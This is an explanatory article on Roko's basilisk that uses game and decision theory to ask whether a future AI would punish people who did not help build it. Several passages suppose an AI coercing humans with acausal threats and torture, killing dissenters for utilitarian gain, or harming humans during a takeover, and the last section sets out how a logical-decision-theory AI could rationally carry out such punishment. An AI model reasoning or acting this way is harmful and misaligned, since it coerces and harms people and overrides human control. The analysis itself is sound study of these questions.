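# Would a future AI punish those who did not help create it? Credibility, existence and hidden information

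## The threat, and the three reasons given for dismissing it

The Basilisk argument, better known as Roko's basilisk, is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human. It holds that such an AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it, because fear of punishment would lead people to create it sooner. A user named Roko posted the argument in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. It is named after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance because, by Roko's reasoning, reading the argument puts people in danger.

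### What Roko claimed

Many of Roko's readers worried about existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). Some gave money to forum founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute, which hoped to see a benevolent superintelligence built. One proposal was to give that AI the goal of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want on reflection.

In Roko's post, this benevolent AI makes the threat. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile account that quotes parts of the deleted post, explains the motive. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI able to save them does more good the earlier it arrives, and it might therefore have reason to frighten people into speeding up its creation. Those at risk were "all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them, so even someone who gave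 half and never opposed the AI could be punished. People who ignored the subject would enjoy the good future the AI brought about, while perhaps the less generous half of the donors suffered in it.

The AI would have no reason to punish people who had never thought of the threat, because it could not have changed their conduct. Roko went further and suggested that the AI would single out people who had considered this argument, because they had the best chance of simulating its reasoning. Later versions do not assume that the AI is benevolent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post whose writer takes the threat more seriously than most of the forum does, replaces the benevolent AI with any superintelligent AI whose goals depend on its own existence.

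Roko offered his argument as a reason not to build such an AI. When a commenter objected that threats of torture would send a mob to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks", as Rob Bensinger recounts in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015). He wanted the designers to choose a goal that ruled out negative incentives against people working to reduce existential risk. Many retellings turn the post into an appeal for donations. Bensinger thinks this mistake comes from confusing a conditional with an argument, since someone who asserts "if we build this AI, it will punish us" may be arguing against building it. Roko also offered worried donors a private way out, which the second half of his title calls "the Quantum Billionaire Trick". They could buy a lottery ticket and firmly resolve to donate the winnings, on the theory that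 a version of them wins in some branch of the quantum universe.

Yudkowsky, who thought the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone afterwards, deleted the post within four hours and banned the topic until October 2015. Other users had already rejected the argument, but the ban made the argument famous and hid their rebuttals, including from the few readers the argument had frightened.

### The order of moves

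First, a person decides whether to help create the AI. Then the AI either comes into existence or doesn't, which is partly a matter of chance from the person's point of view because it depends on many other people and on luck. Finally, if the AI exists, it decides whether to punish.

An ordinary threat begins with the threatener announcing a demand. Here the threatener is an AI that does not yet exist, so nobody announces anything. Writers on the subject call this an acausal threat, meaning one that is never sent and works only because the target predicts what the threatener would do.

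A threat is credible if the threatener would have reason to carry it out after the target refused. The usual test is backward induction, which means working out rational play from the last move of a game to the first. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a small example with the roles reversed, so that humans threaten an AI. A superintelligent AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans decide whether to pay for a sanction. Backward induction starts with what the humans would do after a theft, then works out what the AI would do if it foresaw that. Because the sanction recovers the stolen zinc, the humans have something to gain by imposing it, and the AI has reason to expect that they will.

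A threatener can also set up a threat so that carrying it out requires no further decision. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who can release a virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI system $150 million each, unless the system pays $100 million to have it switched off. Once the virus is released, the researcher needs no motive to do the damage, because it will happen automatically unless the virus is switched off.

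Roko's AI has neither advantage. Punishing people cannot bring forward the date of its creation, because it would already exist. Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted" to punish, but an AI cannot bind itself before it exists, and the people the threat is meant to influence make their choice before then. For the threat to be credible, the AI must have a reason to punish people who have already refused its demand, other than the effects of punishing them. Roko looked for that reason in an unorthodox account of rational choice.

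### Newcomb's problem and two kinds of decision theory

The standard test case for such accounts is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. A very reliable predictor presents a player with two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque. Before the player chooses, the predictor puts $1 million in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and nothing if it predicts that the player will take both.

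Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Here that means taking both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it contains. Yet players who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty. If the predictor is right with probability q, players who take only the opaque box average q × $1,000,000, and players who take both average $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000. The one-boxers average more when q exceeds 0.5005.

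Logical decision theories (mainly timeless, updateless and functional decision theory) also take into account the correlation between an agent's choice and accurate predictions of it. The player and the predictor's model of the player run the same reasoning, so the player should choose as if determining the output of both, and take one box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formalises the difference by having a functional theory compute expected utility through interventions in a model that contains logical links as well as causal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to blackmail in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). After receiving a blackmail letter, their agent compares a world in which following its decision theory means paying blackmailers with one in which it means refusing them, and in the second world the blackmailer would not have sent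 the letter.

Some of these theories also have the agent choose a whole policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might meet. Whether a theory does this is separate from how it treats correlation. In the taxonomy of *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, an agent that uses causal theory to select whole policies takes one box in the Newcomb-type examples. But it defects in an example where an agent using the corresponding evidential theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the world, cooperates.

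In the Basilisk argument, the human has the predictor's role from Newcomb's problem. The person acts first, based on a prediction of what the AI will do, and the AI acts after the person's choice is fixed. Carrying out the threat is like leaving the $1,000 behind, because the AI gives something up and changes nothing that has already happened. But if people could predict that the AI would carry out the threat, fear might have led them to build it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* draws this parallel explicitly. The parallel holds only to the extent that the person can predict the AI, and someone thinking about a superintelligence that nobody has designed is much less reliable than Newcomb's predictor.

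### The objections, and what each side cannot see

The most common objection is that the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone. Once the AI exists, the threat has achieved its purpose, and carrying it out would only use up resources. This objection applies backward induction to the last move. It is decisive if the AI follows causal decision theory, but it needs further argument if the AI follows a logical decision theory.

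Another reply is that an AI cannot punish anyone if people never build it. This is true, and humanity as a whole could protect itself completely by not building the AI. But a single person has much less protection, because they cannot stop everyone else from building it.

The remaining objection is that the AI may lack the evidence to punish the right people. It would have to find out who knew of it and who failed to help, and there may be no record of either. RationalWiki's article makes a stronger claim about people who have died, that simulating them accurately would take an enormous amount of data that no longer exists.

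Behind these objections lie three kinds of hidden information, facts that one party has and another lacks:

- People do not know the AI's real policy. In game theory a player's private characteristics are its type, and an AI that punishes regardless of cost is a different type from one that would merely like people to believe that it does. Someone in 2010 had no means of telling which type, if either, would come to exist.
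- The AI does not know everything about people. Donations leave records, but private thoughts mostly do not, and a secret opponent may look just like someone who never heard of the argument.
- People do not know what other people will do. If nobody gives in, there may be no AI to fear, but each person has to guess how many others will help. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although all would do better if all cooperated. Cooperation here means joint refusal, and the writer expects fear to break it.

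### The target's inequality

A short calculation, original to this reference, shows where each objection applies. It concerns one person who knows of the argument and is deciding whether to help.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | cost of helping |
| P | harm that the punishment does to the person |
| p0 | chance that the AI exists if the person does not help |
| p1 | chance that the AI exists if the person helps |
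| f | chance that an existing AI follows through |
| d | chance that an AI which follows through punishes a given non-helper |
| e | chance that it punishes a given helper, by mistake or otherwise |

A person who does not help pays nothing now and suffers the punishment only if the AI exists, follows through and catches them. The expected cost is p0 × f × d × P. A person who helps pays c for certain and still runs some risk of wrongful punishment, so the expected cost is c + p1 × f × e × P. Helping is the cheaper course when the second sum is smaller than the first, which rearranges to:

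**f × P × (p0 × d − p1 × e) > c**

The objection that the AI gains nothing concerns f, the objection that there may be no AI concerns p0 and p1, and the objection about evidence concerns the gap between d and e. Hidden information affects the same quantities. What people do not know about the AI makes them uncertain about f, and what they do not know about each other makes them uncertain about p0 and p1. What the AI does not know about people narrows the gap between d and e.

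The attacks differ in strength because the storyteller can make the punishment, P, as large as they like. Suppose that helping means a loss of 1,000 units and the punishment a loss of 1,000,000, that one person's help hardly affects whether the AI exists (so p0 and p1 are both about 0.5), and that d is 0.8 and e is 0.2. Helping is then the better choice once f exceeds 1 in 300. If the punishment is a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to 1 in 300,000. Some months after his post, Roko wrote of "1/500 type numbers" for the chance of harm. If that figure stands for the whole product p0 × f × d, and helpers are safe from punishment, helping is the better choice whenever the punishment is more than 500 times as bad as the loss from helping.

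Philosophers call this pattern Pascal's mugging: someone threatens a harm so large that even a tiny probability of it outweighs a modest demand. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips and gives up resources to a stranger who threatens to destroy paperclips across the universe, even though the estimated probability that the threat is credible is only 10⁻¹². An argument that only makes f small is vulnerable to the same tactic.

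The bracket, however, can be zero or negative, and then no punishment is large enough to make helping worthwhile. This happens if the AI cannot tell helpers from non-helpers. Then d equals e, and the bracket becomes d × (p0 − p1), which is at most zero because helping does not make the AI less likely. It also happens if the AI would never exist without this person's help, because then p0 is zero. When the bracket is negative, a larger P strengthens the case for refusing.

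The inequality covers a single AI with a single demand. According to RationalWiki's article, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposing AI. If that AI punished helpers, its punishment would belong on the other side of the inequality and could be as large as P. The inequality also treats f as fixed. If the AI can predict its targets, f may depend on whether they are the kind of people who give in.

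## The case that punishing people after the fact gains nothing

Suppose the AI exists and has identified someone who knew of the Basilisk argument and did nothing to help. Punishing this person takes computing power and energy that the AI could put to other uses. Let K be the value of those resources to the AI, set at 1. The AI's own existence may be worth much more to it, say 100, but it has that 100 whether or not it punishes. It ends up with 99 if it punishes and 100 if it leaves the person alone, so punishment has a payoff of −1 relative to doing nothing.

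A person who works this out in advance, and expects the AI to reason the same way, will expect it not to follow through. That makes f zero in the target's inequality, so the left-hand side is zero however terrible the punishment, and helping means giving up c without becoming any safer. Pascal's mugging therefore doesn't defeat this argument, as long as f is exactly zero.

A superintelligence might be so rich that torturing a few thousand people would use almost none of its resources, but it would still do better by not punishing them. If K were a millionth, the AI would get −0.000001 from punishing and 0 from refraining. Trockel (1986) notes in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* that only each player's ranking of the outcomes matters in a similar game. If K were exactly zero, the AI would be indifferent between punishing and refraining. Anyone defending the Basilisk argument has to find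 a benefit of punishing that is larger than K.

### No physical effect on the past

Yudkowsky gave the best-known statement of this objection in a 2014 Reddit thread, which the Alignment Forum's article on the basilisk reproduces. He called it the most blatant of several obstacles and wrote that an agent that carried out the punishment "just expends resources at no gain to itself". Causal decision theory formalizes the point. By the time the AI can punish anyone, nothing it does can physically cause a better past.

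The Alignment Forum's article gives the example of Alice and Bob. Alice lives first and can read the source code that Bob will one day run. Bob would like her to leave him a large sum of money. If Bob follows causal decision theory, he treats his decision as independent of hers and will not use resources to punish a one-off choice that she has already made. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money. For the same reason, Bob would not reward Alice if she did leave him the money, and people who helped to build such an AI in the hope of a reward would not get one.

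Yudkowsky did not think this objection settled the matter for every rational agent. Many theorists dispute that two rational players must always defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and he pointed out that most of their challenges also implicitly challenge this objection. His own timeless decision theory is one such challenge.

### Selten's chain store

Perhaps the threat would work better against many people, because punishing one of them might frighten the rest. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten published a game in which that hope fails. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one potential competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter their local market, and everyone sees what has happened so far. When a competitor enters, the store either shares the market peacefully or fights a price war. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information,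 Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, lists the payoffs for a single town:

| What happens | Competitor gets | Store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 1 | 5 |
| Competitor enters, store shares | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | 0 | 0 |

The store wants competitors to believe that it will always fight, because it would then collect 5 in every town, or 100 in all. But if the competitor in the 20th town enters, fighting brings the store 0 and sharing brings it 2, and there is no later competitor to deter. The store will share, so the competitor enters. In the 19th town, the only reason to fight would be to deter the 20th competitor, who will enter anyway, so the store shares there too. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, applies the same reasoning to the 18th town and every earlier one. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 40.

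Selten called this a paradox because he found deterrence the more plausible outcome. It is easy to see why. Trockel imagines a store that fights the first seven entrants and so frightens off the next nine. By the 16th town it has earned 9 × 5 = 45, already more than it would get by sharing all 20 markets. But Selten's competitors have full information. They know the store's payoffs and know that it is rational, so it cannot make them think it a predator. (Reputation can work if they are unsure what type of store they face.)

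The game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the store plans to fight every competitor and none ever enters. Neither side could do better by changing only its own plan, and the store loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to. The Basilisk argument describes a similar outcome for a single target, in which the person helps and the AI never has to carry out the punishment. Game theorists call such equilibria imperfect because they depend on a threat that would not be carried out if someone defied it. In Roko's version, the AI demands a donor's entire disposable income, so nearly everyone the threat applies to would defy it.

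The AI is also in a worse position than the chain store. A store that fights in the first town can hope to influence 19 later decisions. The AI exists only after people have made all the decisions that led to its creation, so it has none of them left to influence, like the store after the 20th competitor has entered.

### How far to trust backward induction

Rosenthal doubted that players should rely so heavily on one another's rationality. In his simplest example, Player 1 can take x dollars and end the game, or pass the move to Player 2. Player 2 then chooses between giving both players nothing and giving Player 1 a million dollars and Player 2 one dollar. By backward induction, Player 1 should pass whenever x is below a million, because Player 2 would rather have a dollar than nothing. Rosenthal asked people what value of x would leave them indifferent between taking the money and passing.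 Even when he told them that Player 2 was very sensible, they named a figure below a million.

Someone who ignores the Basilisk argument is in a similar position, relying on the AI not to ruin them even though it would lose very little by doing so. Rosenthal advises treating the other player's move as a gamble, and in one illustration he makes errors more likely when the player loses less by making them. The better of two choices gets a probability of 0.5 + 0.4D, up to a maximum of 1, where D is the difference in payoff. By that rule, an AI that loses 1 by punishing would refrain with probability 0.9. If it lost only 0.1, the probability would fall to 0.54. The size of K therefore matters a great deal under this rule, although it made no difference under strict backward induction.

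Rosenthal chose the formula only as an illustration, so it shouldn't be used to estimate the real value of f. Still, his doubt is a fair criticism of anyone who claims that f is exactly zero, and section one showed that even a tiny f is enough when P is huge.

The possibility that an AI would punish by mistake supports the Basilisk argument less than it first seems to. Such an AI has no motive to single out non-helpers, since punishing a helper would take just as many resources and achieve just as little. In that case d equals e, and helping offers no protection. The threat works only if the AI has some reason to target the people who did not help.

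### Other purposes of punishment

The argument rules out only one purpose of punishment, which is to influence a choice that people have already made. An AI might also punish to deter other people from future acts, to disable an opponent who is still dangerous, or to take retribution for its own sake.

Deterrence failed in Selten's game because everyone could foresee the last round. Rasmusen shows that in a game without a foreseeable last round, punishment can be worthwhile even when it hurts the punisher. Suppose two players each earn 5 a round while they cooperate, and a player who cheats earns 10 once and nothing afterwards, because the other player never cooperates again. Cheating is worthwhile only for a player so impatient that they discount future earnings at more than 100 percent per round. The result still holds if there is a small, constant chance that the game will end after any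 given round, but not if the game has a fixed final date, even when the players are unsure how long before that date it will stop.

An AI that expected to deal with people indefinitely might make examples of some of them to deter others. But it would want to deter acts that could still harm its plans, such as sabotage or disobedience, and nobody could still delay its creation. Punishing people who gave too little in 2010 would be an odd way to discourage such acts when it could punish the people who commit them. It would also have to make the punishment public to deter anyone.

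Disabling an opponent prevents future resistance rather than punishing past conduct. In the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?*, one participant considers an AI that leaves humans alive under surveillance, which they would try to subvert, and asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" Another participant puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%, and estimates that killing humans would increase the AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Both are arguing about what the AI would gain from then on, which is a valid consideration under causal decision theory.

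A 2019 comment on LessWrong applies similar reasoning to a utilitarian AI. Road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year, and the commenter supposes that a self-driving system would halve the toll but that some people would oppose it. The commenter asks why the AI would not kill 100,000 dissenters a year for a net saving of about 500,000 lives. The commenter ignores gentler ways of dealing with dissent and assumes that the AI would consider only the number of deaths when deciding whether to kill. But backward induction cannot rule out these killings, because they would save lives that are still at risk.

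An AI defending itself would differ from the Basilisk in whom it harmed. It would spare a former opponent who had become harmless, and might attack someone who had helped to build it and then turned against it. Past refusal would matter to it only as evidence of what a person might do next. It would have no use for torture once it had made an opponent harmless.

### An AI that wants to punish, or can do nothing else

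Everything so far assumes that the AI values punishment only as a means. If its goals include retribution, it may gain from punishing at the last move. Let R be the value it places on seeing a non-helper suffer. Punishing then gains it R − K, which is 2 if R = 3 and K = 1. The AI can reason strictly causally and still punish, because the suffering it wants would be a future effect of punishing.

Later versions of the chain-store game contain close parallels to an AI that would punish. Trockel describes a "strong" store that makes money from a price war even in the short run, which resembles an AI that enjoys retribution. Trockel also describes an "aggressive" store that has no option except to fight, like an AI whose designers built it to punish and left it no way to reconsider. By backward induction, a competitor who knows that it faces either store will stay out.

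So the argument from waste shows only that the threat itself cannot give an AI a motive to punish non-helpers. An AI could still punish them for other reasons. Roko's reasoning was supposed to derive the motive from the AI's wish to exist sooner, without assuming any spite. If the AI punishes because it likes to, or because somebody programmed it to, then f depends on how likely people are to build such an AI, and the Basilisk argument provides no evidence about that.

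Another comment on LessWrong describes an AI made to reward the people who built it and torture those who had imagined it but not built it. The commenter thinks this restores the prisoner's dilemma, presumably because each person would be safer building it, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did. But somebody would have to choose to design it to torture people.

### Whether a benevolent AI could endorse it

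Roko conceded that punishing donors would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Each day of delay means deaths that a benevolent AI could have prevented, so a threat that brought it about even slightly sooner might prevent more harm than the punishments caused.

That calculation weighs the benefits of the threat against the losses from the punishment, as though the AI were still deciding whether to make the threat. Some theories do have an agent choose its policy from that earlier standpoint, but a causal AI decides after it exists, when any early arrival has already saved whatever lives it was going to save. It has only the punishment left to weigh, and a benevolent AI counts the victim's suffering as a loss. The punishment in section one does 1,000,000 units of harm and uses resources worth 1 unit on the same scale. An AI that is indifferent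 to people loses 1 unit by inflicting it, while one that gives the victim's welfare full weight loses 1,000,001. The argument from waste is therefore far stronger against the benevolent AI that Roko had in mind than against one that cares nothing for people.

Yudkowsky also had an objection that does not depend on decision theory. According to the Alignment Forum's article, he denied that such an AI could count as friendly or even as utilitarian, because torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him as giving a probability of "~0" that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping.

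This reply is most convincing if human values, on reflection, forbid torture outright. If they only treat it as very bad, a utilitarian can answer that saving enough lives would outweigh it, and the question is again whether the punishment saves anyone. Neither man could prove his claim about coherent extrapolated volition, since nobody has worked out what humanity would want on reflection. In practice they disagreed less than their quarrel suggests, since Yudkowsky wrote that if he had expected a design to torture people in this way, he "would just build a different AI instead", which is what Roko was asking for.

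## The case that a rational agent could carry out the threat anyway

The argument from waste considers the AI's choice once the AI exists. A defender of the Basilisk argument can instead compare whole policies, from a point before anyone has decided whether to help. Let G be the value to the AI of existing and K the cost of punishing the people who refused. Let pT be the chance that the AI exists if it has a policy of punishing, and pN the chance that it exists if it has no such policy. With the policy it can expect pT × (G − K), and without it pN × G. The policy is therefore worth the difference:

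**(pT − pN) × G − pT × K**

Suppose that existing is worth 1,000,000 to the AI, that it loses 1 by punishing, and that fear of punishment raises its chance of existing from 0.100 to 0.101. The expected gain is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 and the expected loss is 0.101 × 1 = 0.101, so a policy of punishing is worth about +999.9. But once the AI exists, it gets −1 from punishing and 0 from refraining, so following the policy means choosing the act with the lower payoff.

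With these figures, the AI could lose up to about 9,900 by punishing and the policy would still be worthwhile. If it lost only 1, the threat would need to raise its chance of existing by only about one in ten million. But the policy's value depends on G being very large. If existence were worth only 100 to the AI, as in the example in section two, the policy would be worth 0.1 − 0.101, or −0.001. And if people could not tell a punishing AI from a harmless one, pT would equal pN and the AI would only lose by the policy.

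Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call the earlier standpoint *ex ante* in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), where CDT stands for causal decision theory. The *ex ante* optimal policy is the one an agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly purely hypothetical, point. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box.

It is hard to explain why an AI that already exists should act on a calculation made from a standpoint it no longer occupies, though the arithmetic itself is not controversial. The AI might do so because it bound itself in advance, because it has a disposition that was rational to acquire, or because it follows a logical decision theory.

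### Binding the AI in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that an agent can gain by giving up its freedom to back down later. The philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why someone might want to do this. A wealthy scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He is very good at reading intentions, and he doesn't care whether you drink it. Drinking the toxin is like punishing people after the AI exists, because in both cases all the benefit comes from an earlier belief that it would happen.

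In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines one way to collect the money. Just before midnight, you have yourself strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth, and a time lock releases the toxin at eight. You spend a wretched night and day, but you get a million dollars. A causal decision theorist can endorse this, because the straps cause the scholar to believe you will take the toxin, and that belief causes him to pay.

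Gauthier argued in 1984 that a state could rationally threaten nuclear retaliation without binding itself. The game theorists Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour answered that his calculation made sense only if precommitments ensured that the state would carry out the threat.

Roko's AI would need to commit itself before people decide whether to help create it, but it does not exist until long afterwards. Cooper and colleagues give a close parallel. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on the player's DNA at birth, a causal decision theorist choosing at any point after birth will still take both boxes, because a later commitment cannot change the evidence that the predictor used.

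Once it exists, the AI may have good reason to bind itself to carry out new threats. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that this reason applies only to deals that begin after the AI binds itself. The AI's designers could bind it earlier by building in a mechanism that punishes people, but then the designers would be the ones making the threat.

### A disposition that pays

Much of the philosophical debate is about agents who cannot bind themselves with devices such as straps or time locks and must rely on their own intentions. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a nation whose only reliable protection against nuclear attack is a threat to retaliate. It is confident the threat will work if it really intends to carry it out, but fears its rival would discover a bluff through leaks or spies. If the rival attacked anyway, retaliation would only add pointless harm. As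 David Lewis put it in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), it seems right to form the conditional intention to retaliate and wrong to fulfil it.

Lewis accepted both halves of that result. Gauthier argued in his 1984 article on deterrence that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to act on it. Dworkin took a similar view about legitimacy in *Nuclear Intentions* (1985), holding that if a threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. He contrasted this with the view of Kavka and Lewis, who treated making the threat and carrying it out as logically independent questions.

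In a passage that Parfit (2001) quotes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier argued that a deterrer whose policy has failed should still follow through, because the policy's expected value had depended on her willingness to do so. By the same reasoning, the AI's policy was worth +999.9 only because the AI was prepared to lose 1, so a rational AI would accept the loss.

If you judge every act by its later effects, you know tonight that you will have no reason to drink the toxin tomorrow, so you cannot sincerely intend to drink it, and the scholar will not pay. Gauthier thought it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go best overall, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it leads to.

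Threats can benefit someone who is known to carry them out. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, even when doing so harms them. If people could not deceive one another, everyone would believe this person's threats. A threat-fulfiller whose cooperation was essential to a joint project could demand the largest share of the benefits, and the others would give in because refusing would leave them worse off.

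### Gauthier's second thoughts

A decade later Gauthier decided that his defence of deterrence was mistaken. He now thought that promises and threats differ in an important way, and he illustrated the difference with two stories about neighbouring farmers.

In one story, my crops ripen a week before yours, and you will help me harvest them if I sincerely assure you that I will help with yours. When your turn comes, I have already had your help and am about to move to Florida, so helping you would take work and gain me nothing. But if I keep my word, I still do better than if I had given no assurance and harvested alone. In the other story, we share the upkeep of a lane, and you plan to stop contributing because you know that I need the lane enough to maintain it alone. I threaten to let it fall into ruin if you stop. If you stop anyway and I carry out the threat, I have no usable lane, which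 is worse for me than if I had never threatened you and had maintained it by myself.

Gauthier built his new test on this comparison. By this test, it is rational to honour a commitment if doing so leaves you better off than you would have been without making it. You should help with the harvest, because an assurance has to be honoured only after it has succeeded. You should also drink the toxin, since a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. But you should not ruin the lane, because a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed, and doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never made it.

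The test turned out to be too strict for some promises. Suppose there is an 80% chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to me and a 20% chance that it will be worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. I can expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from the exchange, so I would like to promise my help. But if I would keep the promise only when the exchange turned out to be worth 8 to me, you could expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping me. That is less than the 9 you get by not helping, so you would not help.

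Gauthier's solution was to let an agent commit to a general policy and judge the policy as a whole. For example, a firm might retaliate against every competitor that cuts its prices. One act of retaliation may lose money, but it can still be rational if the firm is better off than it would have been without the policy. Gauthier excluded "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring disaster on the threatener if they failed and so wipe out all the policy's benefits.

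The AI's threat would not be apocalyptic for the AI, since punishing lowers its payoff by only 1. The threat is also a policy aimed at many people, some of whom might comply. Suppose the policy never prevents the AI from existing. Then, if an AI with the policy exists, the probability that it exists because of the threat is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Its expected benefit from the policy is about 9,900, so the policy easily passes Gauthier's test.

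That calculation holds only while the AI doesn't know how it came to exist. If it learned from its development records that fear had not led anyone to help, it would know that the policy had gained it nothing. Punishing would then leave it 1 unit worse off than if it had never had the policy, so by Gauthier's test it should not punish anyone. A superintelligence could probably find out a lot about who built it and why.

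Applying Gauthier's theory here also raises a more basic problem. His agents honour intentions they have formed and policies they have adopted because they want to act consistently with what they have already done. A newly created AI has never assured or threatened anyone, so it has no earlier commitment to honour. His theory could help only if the AI came into existence already disposed to punish and if that disposition could make punishing rational.

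### Can a useful disposition justify a useless act?

Parfit thought that it could not. In his best-known example, Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber says he will start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit says that taking the drug was rational but the acts it causes are still irrational, and he calls this a case of "rational irrationality".

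Gauthier replied that the mad behaviour was useful because it convinced the robber that threats were pointless. In his later paper, Parfit changed the story to remove that benefit. The robber now sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them would still be rational because it results from an advantageous disposition, which Parfit found very hard to believe.

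He develops the point with an example. Two people live on a desert island, and one of them uses a bomb to enslave the other. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, so threatening him is pointless. Then the bomber has a momentary lapse and threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. The victim knows the bomber will do it if he refuses. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die, but he later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they learn that acquiring it made their lives go worse.

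Parfit then supposes that the disposition had earlier saved the victim's life. Acquiring it has therefore made his life go better, and Gauthier's revised view again implies that he should die over a coconut. To avoid this result, Gauthier could say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it is still an advantage. But that would not help the Basilisk argument, because the AI's disposition to punish stops being an advantage once the AI exists.

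Gauthier had also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. According to Parfit, the policy requires only the intention or the disposition, and the costly acts are unwelcome side effects. Parfit seems right about the Basilisk. If anything made people help, it was their expectation of punishment. The punishment itself contributes nothing, and an AI could regard it as a regrettable consequence of having been the kind of AI that people feared.

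Still, an irrational punishment would hurt as much as a rational one, so someone deciding whether to help wants to know whether the AI would actually punish them. If the AI had this disposition and could not get rid of it, it would follow through even if Parfit is right. But a superintelligence that could rewrite its own code would have a strong reason to remove a disposition that no longer benefited it. Parfit's argument is therefore a reason to think that an AI that can change itself is less likely to follow through, provided that it judges the change by its future effects. An AI that uses a logical decision theory might not judge the change that way.

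### Alice, Bob and the same code

Section two introduced Alice, who can read the source code that Bob will one day run, and showed that Bob would not punish her for leaving him no money if he followed causal decision theory. Suppose instead that he follows a logical decision theory. Alice is certain that he will exist. Her gift would be worth 1,000 to him, and punishing her would cost him 1.

Before deciding, Alice works out what Bob's code would do if she left him nothing. Much later, Bob runs that code. Whether it leads him to punish her or let her off, Alice has already predicted his choice, because she followed the same steps. Her prediction and his choice match because the same code determines both, just as two identical calculators give the same answer to the same sum, so the match does not require his choice to cause her prediction.

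The same reasoning lets an agent cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. But the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each and $1 each, and an agent that takes this into account cooperates.

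A logical Bob therefore chooses as if he were settling both what he will do and what Alice predicted. His results depend on how she reacts to her prediction:

| What Bob's code does if Alice leaves nothing | Alice pays when she foresees punishment | Alice never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Punishes her | +1,000 | −1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

If Alice would give in, the punishing code is better for Bob, and he never has to punish her. If she would never give in, the code only costs him money, which is why some decision theorists argue that a rational target should refuse. Bob may not know which Alice would do. If he thought the chance that she would give in was more than 1 in 1,001, the punishing code would be the better choice.

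Now suppose that Alice leaves nothing and Bob learns this. If he treats her refusal as settled and considers only what could still happen, punishing her loses him 1. An agent that reasons about correlations can still reach this conclusion if it first updates on what it has observed, as agents usually do under timeless decision theory. Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after Yudkowsky's timeless theory, removes the updating step. Bob chooses the rule "punish Alice if she leaves nothing" for its average results across all the situations he might have faced, including the ones in which she pays, and he follows it even when doing so leaves him worse off.

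This answers the objection that defeated binding commitment. Bob's code only has to determine what he does, and Alice only has to be able to work that out. Bob need not have done anything, or even existed, before she chose. If the AI reasoned this way, it would base its decision on the formula at the start of this section and accept a loss of 1 as part of a policy worth 999.9. It would also have no reason to rewrite itself, because it would judge the rewriting as part of its policy too.

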